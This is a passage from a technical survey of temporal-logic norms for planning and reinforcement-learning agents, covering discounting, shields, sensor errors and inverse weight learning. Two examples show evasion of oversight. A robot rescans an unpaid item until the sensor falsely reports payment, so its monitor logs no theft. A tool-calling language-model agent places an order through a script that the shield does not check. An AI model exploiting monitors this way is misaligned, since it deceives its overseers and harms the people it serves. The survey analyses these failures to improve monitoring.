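| Broken glass would damage the robot and injures the person on each visit to the room | Vacuums the glass | 200 | Ignores the glass for even one step | At least 5,001 |
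| The same, but the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone | Warns the person and leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuums the glass | 200 |

Waiting for the puddle means suspending the cleaning norm for three steps, which costs $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 = 2.9701$. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes and cleans it. Ignoring the glass for one step costs 1 for the dirty room and $40{,}000 \times 0.125 = 5{,}000$ for the risk of injury. (The planner's own estimate in advance should be about 40,000, for the reason given above, but the robot would still vacuum the glass.)

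In the last scenario, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who has a 0.8 probability of still being on the phone by then. The expected cost of interrupting is therefore $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 = 3.96$. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

These choices seem reasonable, but the cleaning norm has a weakness. It uses a single proposition, *roomsClean*, for the whole home. Once the robot has decided to leave the glass for ever, it suspends the norm at every step, so further messes add no penalty and it has no reason to clean them up. This problem doesn't appear in the simulation because the person in the last scenario makes no new messes. A separate copy of the norm for each room or each mess would fix it.

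### How discounting changes priorities

The robot's decision to leave the glass depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. At 0.99, a violation of the cleaning norm that lasts for ever costs 100, which is half the cost of damaging the robot once. At 0.999, it costs $1/(1-0.999) = 1{,}000$. Warning the person and leaving the glass then costs

$$5 \times 0.999 \times 0.8 + 1{,}000 \approx 1{,}004,$$

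so the robot vacuums the glass and accepts the damage for 200. The choice switches at a discount factor of about 0.995, with all four weights unchanged.

A low discount factor also encourages the robot to put things off. Suppose it has already warned the person and considers vacuuming the glass $k$ steps later. At 0.99, the cost of the dirty room and the damage is

$$100\,(1 - 0.99^k) + 200 \times 0.99^k = 100 + 100 \times 0.99^k .$$

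This cost falls with every step of delay, so the robot never vacuums. At 0.999, the cost is $1{,}000 - 800 \times 0.999^k$, which rises with delay, so the robot should vacuum at once.

If each time step were half as long, the puddle would take six steps to evaporate and the penalty for waiting would be about 5.85, while the penalty for the damage would still be 200. A designer who shortens the time step without adjusting the weights therefore also changes how the robot trades off a temporary mess against lasting damage.

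Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They chose discounting because it keeps the total finite, and they are not satisfied with the alternatives either. Planning for a fixed number of steps is similarly short-sighted. Minimising the average cost per step ignores temporary violations, so a single injury would not count, despite its weight of 40,000. A strict ranking of the cleaning norm and the damage norm would make the choice about the glass independent of the discount factor, but it has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

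### Other measures of partial success

An earlier approach by Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, gives each formula a reward and finds the trajectory with the highest total reward for the formulas it satisfies. It uses a single search instead of planning separately for every subset of the formulas, and it works only in deterministic environments.

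One of their motivating examples is a car that leaves its lane briefly to pass a parked vehicle. Their measure does not suit this example very well, because a car that leaves its lane even once has violated "always stay in the lane" and loses the whole reward, so it gains nothing by moving back. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) suits the example better. As Kasenberg and Scheutz describe it, the automaton can skip a time step for a penalty, much as in their own method, but again only in deterministic environments.

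Some tasks fail because part of them turns out to be impossible. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, consider a security robot that has to check every office in a building and finds some of the doors closed. It should still check as many offices as it can. They measure its progress by how close the automaton is to an accepting state. The distance $d(q)$ is 0 for an accepting state, and for any other state from which the automaton can still reach acceptance it is

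$$d(q) = \min_{q'} \left[ d(q') + \frac{1}{|\delta_{q,q'}|} \right],$$

where $q'$ ranges over the possible next states and $|\delta_{q,q'}|$ is the number of labels that take the automaton from $q$ to $q'$. The idea is that a move that more labels can trigger is probably easier to make.

Suppose a robot must bring home the glasses and the watch, in any order, and the automaton reads one proposition for each item. Bringing home one item then counts as half the task. The distance is 1 at the start and falls to 1/2 once the robot has brought the glasses, because two labels then complete the task (the watch alone, or both propositions together).

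Lacerda and colleagues' planner first maximises the probability of finishing the task, then maximises the expected progress, and finally minimises the expected cost, such as time. It stops counting the cost once no further progress is possible, since the total could otherwise be infinite. They reject discounting as a way to keep the total finite because a discounted sum cannot be clearly interpreted as, say, an expected completion time.

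In *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska object that this distance suits only a narrow range of tasks, such as visiting several places in any order, and leads to undesirable behaviour in others. The formula shows one reason. If the robot breaks a rule about what to avoid, the automaton may no longer be able to reach acceptance. The robot then keeps credit for earlier progress but can earn no more, so it has no reason to limit the damage. The distance also depends only on the automaton, so it does not reflect whether the watch matters more than the glasses.

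In their own method, the user sets a penalty for treating one proposition as another. Their example is a robot that must carry a tray of dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or passing through the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct route, on which the robot succeeds with probability 0.6. The route through the bedroom is completely safe. The user sets a penalty of 1 for treating the bedroom as the common room, and 10 for treating either room as the kitchen. The robot can then succeed with probability 0.6 and no penalty, or with probability 1 and a penalty of 1.

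The penalty for a trajectory is the lowest total penalty of the substitutions that would make it satisfy the formula. Each label needs its own substitution, so a robot that spent three steps in the bedroom would incur a penalty of 3. This is again a penalty per time step, but the user can set a different value for each kind of violation.

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska also simulated a robot that had to visit three regions in order on a grid of 100 cells while avoiding obstacles. Without substitutions, it succeeded with probability 0.36. At an expected cost of 1.9, the probability rose to 0.88, mainly because the robot could skip a region that was hard to reach. At a cost of 5.7, the probability was 1, but only because the robot stayed where it started and used substitutions to treat its own cell as each of the three regions. A probability of success therefore means little in this method without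 the cost. Planning becomes harder as the user allows more substitutions, because the number of actions in the product can grow exponentially.

### Duties that follow a violation

People often have a further duty once they have broken a rule. For a shopping robot, it might be "if you have taken something without paying, bring it back". Let *stolen* stand for *leftStore* ∧ *holding* ∧ ¬*bought*. The designer can then add

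G (*stolen* → F *returned*).

This formula has its own automaton, which still records an unmet duty after the theft, so the robot has a reason to return even if the prohibition counts each violation only once. The prohibition is still needed because the new formula alone would let the robot borrow anything. The formula is neither safe nor co-safe, so the 2020 ShopWorld planner could not handle it, but a planner for LTLf could.

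Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may still be unsuitable for legal norms. He invents a privacy act with three sections:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

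Suppose a company collects personal and medical information without a court order, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it still broke the law by collecting medical information. Governatori consulted about a dozen legal professionals, and they all agreed.

His LTL version gives the opposite result. Let $A$ be collecting personal information and $D$ be collecting medical information. He writes a prohibition of $A$ as G ¬$A$. In most logics of obligation, an act is permitted if it is not forbidden, so "$A$ is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬$A$. This is equivalent to F $A$, which only means that $A$ happens at some point. The third section becomes G ¬$A$ → G ¬$D$. If the company breaks the first rule by collecting personal information, G ¬$A$ is false and the whole formula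 is vacuously true, so the third rule no longer restricts the company.

The problem is this translation of "permitted", and Governatori says he has shown only that one formalisation fails. If *order* means that there is a court order, G ¬($D$ ∧ ¬*order*) gives the right result, because under this act the permission depends on nothing else. Governatori objects to a similar proposal on the grounds that people would have to do the legal reasoning before they could write the formula. That is little work for a shop with a handful of rules, but it would be a serious burden for a real statute, in which many provisions may refer to one another.

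### Penalising violations directly

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan accept that no LTL formula faithfully represents an obligation, so they use formulas to describe violations instead. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, and a restraining bolt is a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.) They write a violation of "if $b$, then $a$ is obligatory" as F ($b$ ∧ ¬$a$), and an agent that learns by trial and error receives a penalty whenever this formula comes true. Rewarding compliance would be riskier, because an agent could prolong its run to keep collecting rewards for a rule that never applied.

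After each penalty, the automaton resets so that it can detect the next violation. For a duty to maintain some condition, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, as if the agent had suspended the norm for that step. For other duties, it returns to its initial state. The agent does not have to choose whether to keep or suspend each norm, so the number of actions does not grow with the number of norms. The total is still a discounted count of violations, so the choice of discount factor matters here too.

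Neufeld and colleagues treat a permission as an exception to a prohibition. When the agent performs the permitted act, it receives a reward that exactly cancels the penalty. They tested the method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. Bandits attack anyone who enters certain areas.

In the first experiment, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid the dangerous areas. The only route to the market led through one of them. With only the norm to avoid danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area but avoided another, although crossing it would have yielded more resources.

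The second experiment tested a duty that applies after a rule is broken. The merchant had to avoid dangerous areas, but if bandits attacked it in one, it had to give up its goods rather than fight. The simulation forced it through the first dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It avoided the second.

The third tested a permission. The merchant was forbidden to cut wood, but after 15 steps it could do so if it had none. It passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again.

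An algorithm calculated the penalties from the designer's ranking of the norms, but the size of a penalty does not measure the importance of its norm. In the first experiment, the penalty was 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, although the market norm ranked higher. This is presumably because the merchant already earned a reward for selling at the market and needed only a small extra incentive to go there. Calculating these two penalties took about two and a half hours, which Neufeld and colleagues recognise as a serious limitation. The calculation also relies on a form of value iteration, so it needs the transition probabilities that the learning agent is supposed to do without.

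None of the three experiments includes a permission that depends on another permission, which is what caused the trouble in Governatori's privacy act. A designer could penalise F ($D$ ∧ ¬*order*), and the company would then receive the penalty for collecting medical information whether or not it destroyed the personal information. The defence in the second section would need a formula of its own, which penalises collecting personal information without an order unless the company destroys it before accessing it:

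F ($A$ ∧ ¬*order* ∧ ¬(¬*access* U *destroy*)).

Both formulas match the lawyers' verdict, but the designer has to work out from the act that the permission in the third section depends on the court order in the first.

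## When transition probabilities are unknown or propositions are misread

A planner needs the transition probabilities and the correct label of every state, and a robot in a real shop may have neither. If it doesn't know how often the card reader fails, it can learn by trial and error, but practice does not help, and can make things worse, when a sensor sometimes misreads whether an item is paid for.

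### Rewarding a learner through the automaton

The designer knows the automaton in full even when the shop is unknown. After each step, a program updates the automaton with the label of the new state and gives the robot a reward if the automaton has accepted. The robot then learns in the product MDP without knowing its transition probabilities. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in product state $s$. When the robot moves to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the program adjusts the estimate:

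$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Such algorithms are "model-free" because they never estimate the transition probabilities. A model-based learner estimates them first and then plans as before, but Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that having to store the model restricts this approach to small state spaces.

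Knowing the automaton can also speed up learning. After one step in the shop, the program can compute where that step would have led from every automaton state and update the estimates for all of them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* uses this idea, under the name "counterfactual imagining", in an algorithm that needs fewer samples than earlier ones.

### How discounting misleads the learner

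As in planning, discounting can make a chance of early success look better than certain success later. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when the automaton for its errand accepts, and can choose between two routes.

| Route | Probability of success | Delay before acceptance | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 20 steps | 0.818 | 0.980 |
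| Short | 0.9 | None | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robot switches from the short route to the long one at a discount factor of about 0.9947. A planner could compute this threshold in advance, but a learner does not know the delays and success rates that determine it.

For rules about the infinite future, a higher discount factor may not help. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that is certain to accept every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of accepting at every step and a 0.5 probability of never accepting. If the rule is to keep returning to the charger, the first policy is better. But if every acceptance earns a reward of 1, the first policy earns an average of 0.1 per step and the second earns 0.5, so the second still earns more as the discount factor approaches 1.

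Hahn and colleagues also found a fault in a scheme by Sadigh and colleagues (2014), which derives rewards from one pair of a Rabin automaton at a time. Their counterexample is a grid of four cells, which we can picture as a room with docks in two opposite corners. The robot starts in a third corner, and the fourth is forbidden. It can rest or move to a neighbouring corner, with each of the two neighbours equally likely. The rule is to settle at one of the docks and never enter the forbidden corner. The robot can satisfy this with certainty by moving once and then resting. But each dock has its own Rabin pair, so a robot that learns from one pair gets no reward at the other dock. If it arrives there first, it moves on. Across all runs, it ends up in the forbidden corner one time in three.

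### Reward schemes with a guarantee

Hahn and colleagues avoid both problems with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and an extra final state, a construction that Kalagarla and colleagues later used in their linear program. Each accepting transition leads to the final state with probability $1 - \zeta$, and the robot earns a reward only when it arrives there. A robot that keeps taking accepting transitions, however rarely, will eventually earn the reward. A robot that stops taking them may already have reached the final state by chance, so the probability of reaching that state is at least the probability of satisfying the formula. The two probabilities converge as $\zeta$ approaches 1.

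Let $\Delta$ be the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best, and let $f$ be the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy makes before the robot settles into its final set of states. Hahn and colleagues prove that the learner's best policy is also best for the formula if

$$(1-\zeta)\, f < \Delta.$$

For example, suppose one policy makes 20 accepting transitions and then gets stuck forever, while another satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 and makes no accepting transitions before it settles. The first reaches the final state with probability $1 - \zeta^{20}$, which is 0.878 at $\zeta = 0.9$ and 0.182 at $\zeta = 0.99$. The robot therefore wrongly chooses the first policy at 0.9, but chooses the second at 0.99. The condition guarantees the right choice for any $\zeta$ above 0.96.

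If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any $\zeta$ strictly between 0 and 1 works in theory. In practice, the learner may be unable to distinguish such a policy from one that fails. With $\zeta = 0.5$, a policy that gets stuck after 20 accepting transitions still reaches the final state with probability about 0.999999. Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning on a similar problem for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. At low values of $\zeta$, its estimate for a policy that never satisfies the formula was as high as its estimate for one that always does. The estimate for the failing policy reached the true value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

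A high $\zeta$ also delays the reward. At 0.99, the robot makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that learning therefore requires long episodes, and proposes rewards that arrive earlier.

Bozkurt and colleagues instead give a reward of $1 - \gamma_B$ in every accepting state and use two discount factors. The learner discounts the future by $\gamma_B$ in accepting states and by $\gamma$ in all others. Both factors approach 1, but $\gamma$ must do so faster:

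$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} = 0.$$

Time between acceptances then costs almost nothing. The table applies the schemes to the two charging policies.

| What the learner maximises | Certain to accept every ten steps | Accepts at every step with probability 0.5, otherwise never |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of reaching the final state | 1 | 0.5 |
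| Return with $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$ | 0.991 | 0.5 |

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that when $\gamma$ is above some threshold, the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. They tested the discount factors in the table on a grid of 20 cells, where a robot had to settle in a safe cell without entering an unsafe one. From one corner, the shortest route had a 0.2 chance of passing through an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that avoided this risk.

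Setting $\gamma$ to exactly 1 would remove the penalty for waiting, and many earlier papers allow it. But the equations for the values then have several solutions, as they did for the loop of pickUp and putDown, and a learner that starts with an estimate of 1 may never correct it. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that the solution is unique again if the values in all loops that never accept are required to be 0.

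Rules with several recurring tasks need a record of which tasks are done. Oura and colleagues add this record to the automaton and reward the robot only for tasks it has not yet done in the current round. A robot that must repeatedly visit the charger and the delivery desk therefore can't keep collecting rewards by staying at the charger. The method learns an optimal policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1. However, Oura and colleagues count a policy as satisfying a formula if it has any probability above 0 of doing so, which is a much weaker standard than requiring the highest attainable probability.

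### What practice cannot guarantee

All these schemes require a parameter close enough to 1, but how close depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no reward scheme can remove this difficulty entirely.

Yang and colleagues use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and every environment, the learner must produce, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The number of samples may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that this is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "hold the trinket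 for the first two steps". The prohibition and the errand do not meet this condition, although the prohibition is safe and the errand is co-safe.

A payment machine with two buttons illustrates the proof. Each press of one button completes the payment with probability $p$, and each press of the other permanently blocks the card with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot does not know which button is which. If it always presses the payment button, it satisfies F *paid* with probability 1. Swapping the buttons gives a second possible machine. For any policy, the success probabilities in the two machines add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both.

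Until the robot has seen a payment or a blocked card, it can only guess. The probability that it has seen neither after $N$ presses is $(1-p)^N$, and its guess is then wrong at least half the time in one of the two machines. It therefore needs $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta$, or

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is 22 presses for $p = 0.1$, 2,302 for $p = 0.001$ and about 2.3 million for $p = 10^{-6}$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no number of presses chosen in advance is enough for every machine. The argument still holds if the robot can start again with a new card as often as it likes.

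Yang and colleagues extend the proof to other formulas by using a loop in each formula's automaton. If no fixed time limit is always enough to settle whether a formula is true, some loop keeps it true or false while the loop repeats, but another continuation can still reverse the result. They label the states of the two machines so that the rare event triggers this reversal. For the prohibition, the loop represents waiting in the shop, and a theft reverses the result.

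This result does not apply to discounted rewards because they give little weight to the distant future. At $\gamma = 0.999$, an event that takes a million steps on average to occur barely affects the return, so the learner can ignore it. For the same reason, a discounted reward can misrepresent the formula.

Extra assumptions can restore the guarantee:

- **A deadline.** If the prohibition covers only the first 100 steps of a trip, its truth is settled by then.
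- **A lower bound on the transition probabilities.** If $p$ is at least 0.01, 230 presses are enough in the example. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that uses a bound of this kind.
- **A limit on how long the environment takes to show its long-run behaviour.** *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) measures this by the "ε-recurrence time", roughly how long finite trajectories take to match the recurrent behaviour of infinite ones. The number of samples is polynomial once this time is included as a parameter. In the payment machine, it grows as $p$ shrinks, so this does not contradict the impossibility result.

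A learner can also report how good its policy is instead of guaranteeing a level of quality in advance. Yang and colleagues mention a method by Ashok and colleagues (2019) that returns a policy and an $\varepsilon$ when its time runs out, though $\varepsilon$ may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The impossibility result is about worst-case environments, so a robot may still learn quickly in an ordinary shop. But a developer can't derive a guarantee from the number of training episodes alone.

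### Learning a reward and a rule together

Learning is even harder when the robot also has a reward to maximise. Neufeld and colleagues' merchant learned from a reward and penalties for violations. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) deals with tasks that continue indefinitely, using average reward and a class of specifications that includes all of LTL.

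Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add rules to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network policy in small, limited updates. In their method, PPO-LTL, an automaton monitors each rule and emits a cost when the agent violates it. The designer sets a limit $d_k$ on the average cost of rule $k$. After each update, the program compares the measured cost $\hat J_k$ with this limit and adjusts the weight $\lambda_k$ of the rule:

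$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha_\lambda(\hat J_k - d_k)\big).$$

The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once the agent stays below it, so the designer chooses the limit instead of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested a strict and a relaxed version in two simulators. In ZonesEnv, a robot moves among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". In CARLA, a car drives through a town and should avoid collisions and stay in its lane. The baselines included plain PPO, PPO-Mask (which overrides imminent unsafe actions with fixed responses such as hard braking), a shielded version of PPO, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight of a cost in the same way but doesn't track temporal rules. The results are averages over three training runs.

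| Method | ZonesEnv: reward | ZonesEnv: wall-hit rate | CARLA: collision rate | CARLA: share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 | 0.013 |
| PPO-Mask | 10.14 | 6.0% | 0.408 | 0.010 |
| PPO-Shielding | 15.92 | 12.0% | 0.267 | 0.072 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, strict | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 | 0.236 |

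The evidence that PPO-LTL reduces violations is mixed, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. In ZonesEnv, plain PPO hit walls less often than either version of PPO-LTL. PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward, but Zhang and colleagues call that reward deceptive because the method incurred a cost of 56.98 for breaking the temporal rules. They give no corresponding cost for PPO-LTL, so it is hard to tell how much better it followed those rules.

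In CARLA, the strict version reduced the collision rate by 45 per cent compared with plain PPO. However, the standard deviation of each rate was about 0.11, which is large for three runs. The results also list averages of 154.3 collisions for the strict version and 8.0 for plain PPO, which are hard to reconcile with the rates. When Zhang and colleagues removed the collision rule, the collision rate was 0.159, slightly lower than in the relaxed version with all the rules. A variant with only a loose collision rule had a route completion of 0.269, higher than any version with temporal rules, but the standard deviation was 0.297.

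The paper's convergence theorem does not guarantee safety either. It shows that training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help. Some of the error terms do not shrink with longer training, and the theorem does not bound the number of violations during training or afterwards. Even an agent whose policy met every cost limit exactly could break rules deliberately within the limit, as with the probability bounds discussed earlier. However, the method adds little training time. Training in ZonesEnv took 235 seconds, compared with 226 for plain PPO.

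### Blocking actions before they break a rule

A robot trained with penalties has to steal before it can learn not to. Shielding removes dangerous actions, such as leaving without paying for a trinket, before the robot can choose them, much as the planner did for a hard constraint. The robot chooses among the remaining actions, so the shop is safe during training as well.

The shield sometimes has to look more than one step ahead. If a moving walkway carries the robot out of the shop, the shield has to stop it from stepping onto the walkway with an unpaid trinket. A program can find all such states before learning begins. It starts with every product state except those in which the rule is already broken. It then removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the states that remain, the shield allows only actions whose possible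 outcomes all stay in the set.

The program needs a list of the possible outcomes, but not their probabilities. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) first builds a permissive strategy, which allows several actions, and then uses reinforcement learning to choose among them.

This protection depends on the model's accuracy. If the model omits the walkway, the shield lets the robot step onto it. If the model includes a tiny chance that the till fails to register a payment, a strict shield forbids shopping, as a strict priority does. Allowing small risks would require the transition probabilities, which the learner does not have. In ZonesEnv, the shielded baseline of Zhang and colleagues hit walls more often than any other method, which they attribute to difficulties with continuous motion. A shield with an accurate model would have prevented avoidable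 collisions, so the result is better evidence about that particular shield than about shielding in general.

Shielding also does little for errands, because the robot can wait for ever without taking an action that the shield would block.

A shield can also check a language-model agent that acts by calling software tools. Suppose an online shopping assistant must not place an order before the user approves it. The rule is (¬*order*) W *approved*, and a program checks each tool call against the rule's automaton before executing it. The program doesn't need a model of the agent's behaviour, but it must identify every call that can place an order. If the agent can write a script that submits the order form, a shield that recognises only the official ordering tool won't detect orders placed that way.

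### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a scanner reports *bought* for 1 in 100 unpaid items. If the robot leaves with one of these items, the automaton stays in the state In force because it reads only the label, and the log records no violation. A shield that relies on the same label does not prevent the theft.

A learner can find ways to exploit errors even at a rate of 1 in 100, though that rate may be tolerable for a robot that rarely leaves with an unpaid item by accident. Suppose the robot can scan an item repeatedly, the label keeps the latest result, and each scan is wrong independently of the others. The robot with 20 dollars can pick up the trinket, scan it until the scanner reports *bought*, which takes 100 scans on average, and then leave. Every trip is then a theft, but the automata record that the robot completed its errand and obeyed the prohibition every time.

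The form of the rule determines how errors accumulate. Suppose the sensor takes a fresh reading at every step, again with independent errors. The prohibition G ¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding* ∧ ¬*bought*) applies at every step outside, so if a thief carries the trinket outside for three steps, the automaton misses the theft only if all three readings are wrong, which has a one in a million chance. The rule (¬*exitWithItem*) W *pay* is much more vulnerable because a single false report of *pay* moves the automaton permanently to Paid. If the sensor makes this error with probability 0.01 per step, the probability of at least one such error in 100 steps in the shop is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

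The comparison reverses if the sensor instead fails to recognise 1 in 100 paid items, again independently at each step. A robot that has paid for an item and carries it outside for 100 steps then has the same 0.63 probability of causing a false alarm under the prohibition.

A second sensor can reduce missed thefts. If both must report *bought* and their errors are independent, only 1 in 10,000 unpaid items passes. But if each sensor recognises 99 per cent of paid items, the pair recognises only about 98 per cent. A second sensor also doesn't help if both misread the same faulty tag. Where possible, it's better to take *bought* from the till's payment record, because scanning an item again can't change that record.

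If the labels remain uncertain, the program can keep a probability for each possible state of the automaton instead of a single current state. For payment, let $b$ be the probability that the item is paid for, given the robot's actions and all earlier readings. If the scanner reports *bought* for 99 per cent of paid items and 1 per cent of unpaid ones, a reading of *bought* changes this probability to

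$$b' = \frac{0.99\,b}{0.99\,b + 0.01\,(1-b)}.$$

A robot that has tried to pay at a till that works 90 per cent of the time starts with $b = 0.9$, and one reading of *bought* raises this to 0.9989. Repeated scanning no longer helps a robot that has never tried to pay, because it starts with $b = 0$ and scans cannot change that.

The resulting problem is a partially observable MDP, in which the robot chooses actions based on the probabilities of states it cannot observe directly. It is much harder to solve than an ordinary MDP because these probabilities can take infinitely many values. A simpler option is to let the robot leave only when $b$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.999. The honest robot would then need a second reading of *bought*, which raises $b$ to about 0.99999 if the errors are independent.

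Both options depend on the scanner's error rates, and testing it on randomly chosen items can give misleading rates. If the scanner misreads every foil-wrapped item and no others, and 1 in 100 items has foil wrapping, the test shows an error rate of 1 per cent. A robot that has learned to steal only foil-wrapped items faces an error rate of 100 per cent. The designer should therefore measure the error rates again on the items the trained robot carries out of the shop.

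## Finding the weights from behaviour and asking the agent why

Few designers could readily say how many missed errands are as bad as one theft. According to *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), end users have the same trouble, so the paper infers weights from their preferences. A program can also infer weights from the behaviour of someone who already balances the rules well. Once the agent is acting on its weights, a user can ask it why it acted as it did, and the answers may show that a weight or priority is wrong.

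### Inferring weights from demonstrations

Kasenberg and Scheutz call their 2018 method "inverse norm conflict resolution". It takes a model of the environment, a list of norms in LTL and some recorded trajectories of a demonstrator, and it returns one non-negative weight per norm. The weights sum to 1, since multiplying them all by the same number would not change anyone's behaviour. The program works as follows:

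1. **Lift the trajectories.** It runs each trajectory through the norms' automata, which turns every state into a product state.
2. **Build the observed policy $\pi^o$.** In each product state that the demonstrator visited, it treats every action the demonstrator took there at least once as permissible, and gives these actions equal probability. In all other states it treats every action as permissible.
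3. **Predict a policy from the current weights $w$.** It computes the expected violation cost $\text{Viol}_w(s,a)$ of each action and favours the cheaper ones:

$$\pi_w(s,a) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\text{Viol}_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\,\text{Viol}_w(s,a')}}.$$

4. **Compare the two.** In each visited state it computes their relative entropy, which is zero when they agree:

$$C_w(s) = \sum_a \pi^o(s,a) \log \frac{\pi^o(s,a)}{\pi_w(s,a)}.$$

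 The objective is the expected discounted sum of these values under the observed policy. Unvisited states count as zero. (The paper's text assigns the zero to the visited states, which must be a slip, because nothing would then be left to minimise.)

5. **Adjust the weights.** If the demonstrator's actions violate a norm more than the predicted policy does, the norm's weight falls. If they violate it less, the weight rises. The program then moves the result to the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and repeats from step 3 until the values settle.

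The last step is projected gradient descent. The prediction is the Boltzmann policy $\pi_w$ instead of the optimal policy for two reasons. Gradient descent needs a prediction that changes smoothly with the weights, and relative entropy is undefined if the prediction gives an observed action zero probability. A larger $\beta$ brings $\pi_w$ closer to the optimal policy.

To see the method at work, consider a shopper with 20 dollars who can either miss the errand, at a cost of $w_e$, or steal, at a cost of $w_r$. The shopper always leaves with nothing. With $\beta = 150$, the value in the experiment below, the comparison gives:

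| $w_r$ | $w_e$ | Predicted probability of leaving with nothing | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000003 |

Raising $w_r$ beyond 0.55 gains almost nothing, so the program's objective gives no basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.99. A shopper who cares slightly more about honesty than about the errand behaves exactly like one who cares far more about honesty.

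### Four demonstrators on a grid

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a grid of 3 × 3 cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. One norm tells it to be in the top-left "good cell" at every step (weight $w_1$), and the other tells it never to be in the "bad cell" directly between the two (weight $w_2$). Moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and otherwise go in one of the other three directions. The best behaviour depends on the ratio of the weights:

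- With $w_2$ below about $1.82\,w_1$, the agent goes straight through the bad cell.
- From there up to $9.5\,w_1$, it goes round through the centre of the grid.
- From there up to $14\,w_1$, it takes the long way along the right-hand side.
- Above $14\,w_1$, it gives up on the good cell and just keeps away from the bad one.

The forward planner produced ten demonstrations of ten steps for each of these regimes. The learner also received two distracting norms that the demonstrator did not have, one for avoiding the good cell and one for staying in the bad cell.

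| Regime | True ($w_1$, $w_2$) | Recovered ($w_1$, $w_2$) | Recovered weights of the distracting norms | Same policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.668, 0.332) | 0, 0 | Yes |
| Through the centre | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.324, 0.673) | 0.002, 0 | Yes |
| Right-hand side | (0.08, 0.92) | (0.082, 0.898) | 0, 0.019 | Yes |
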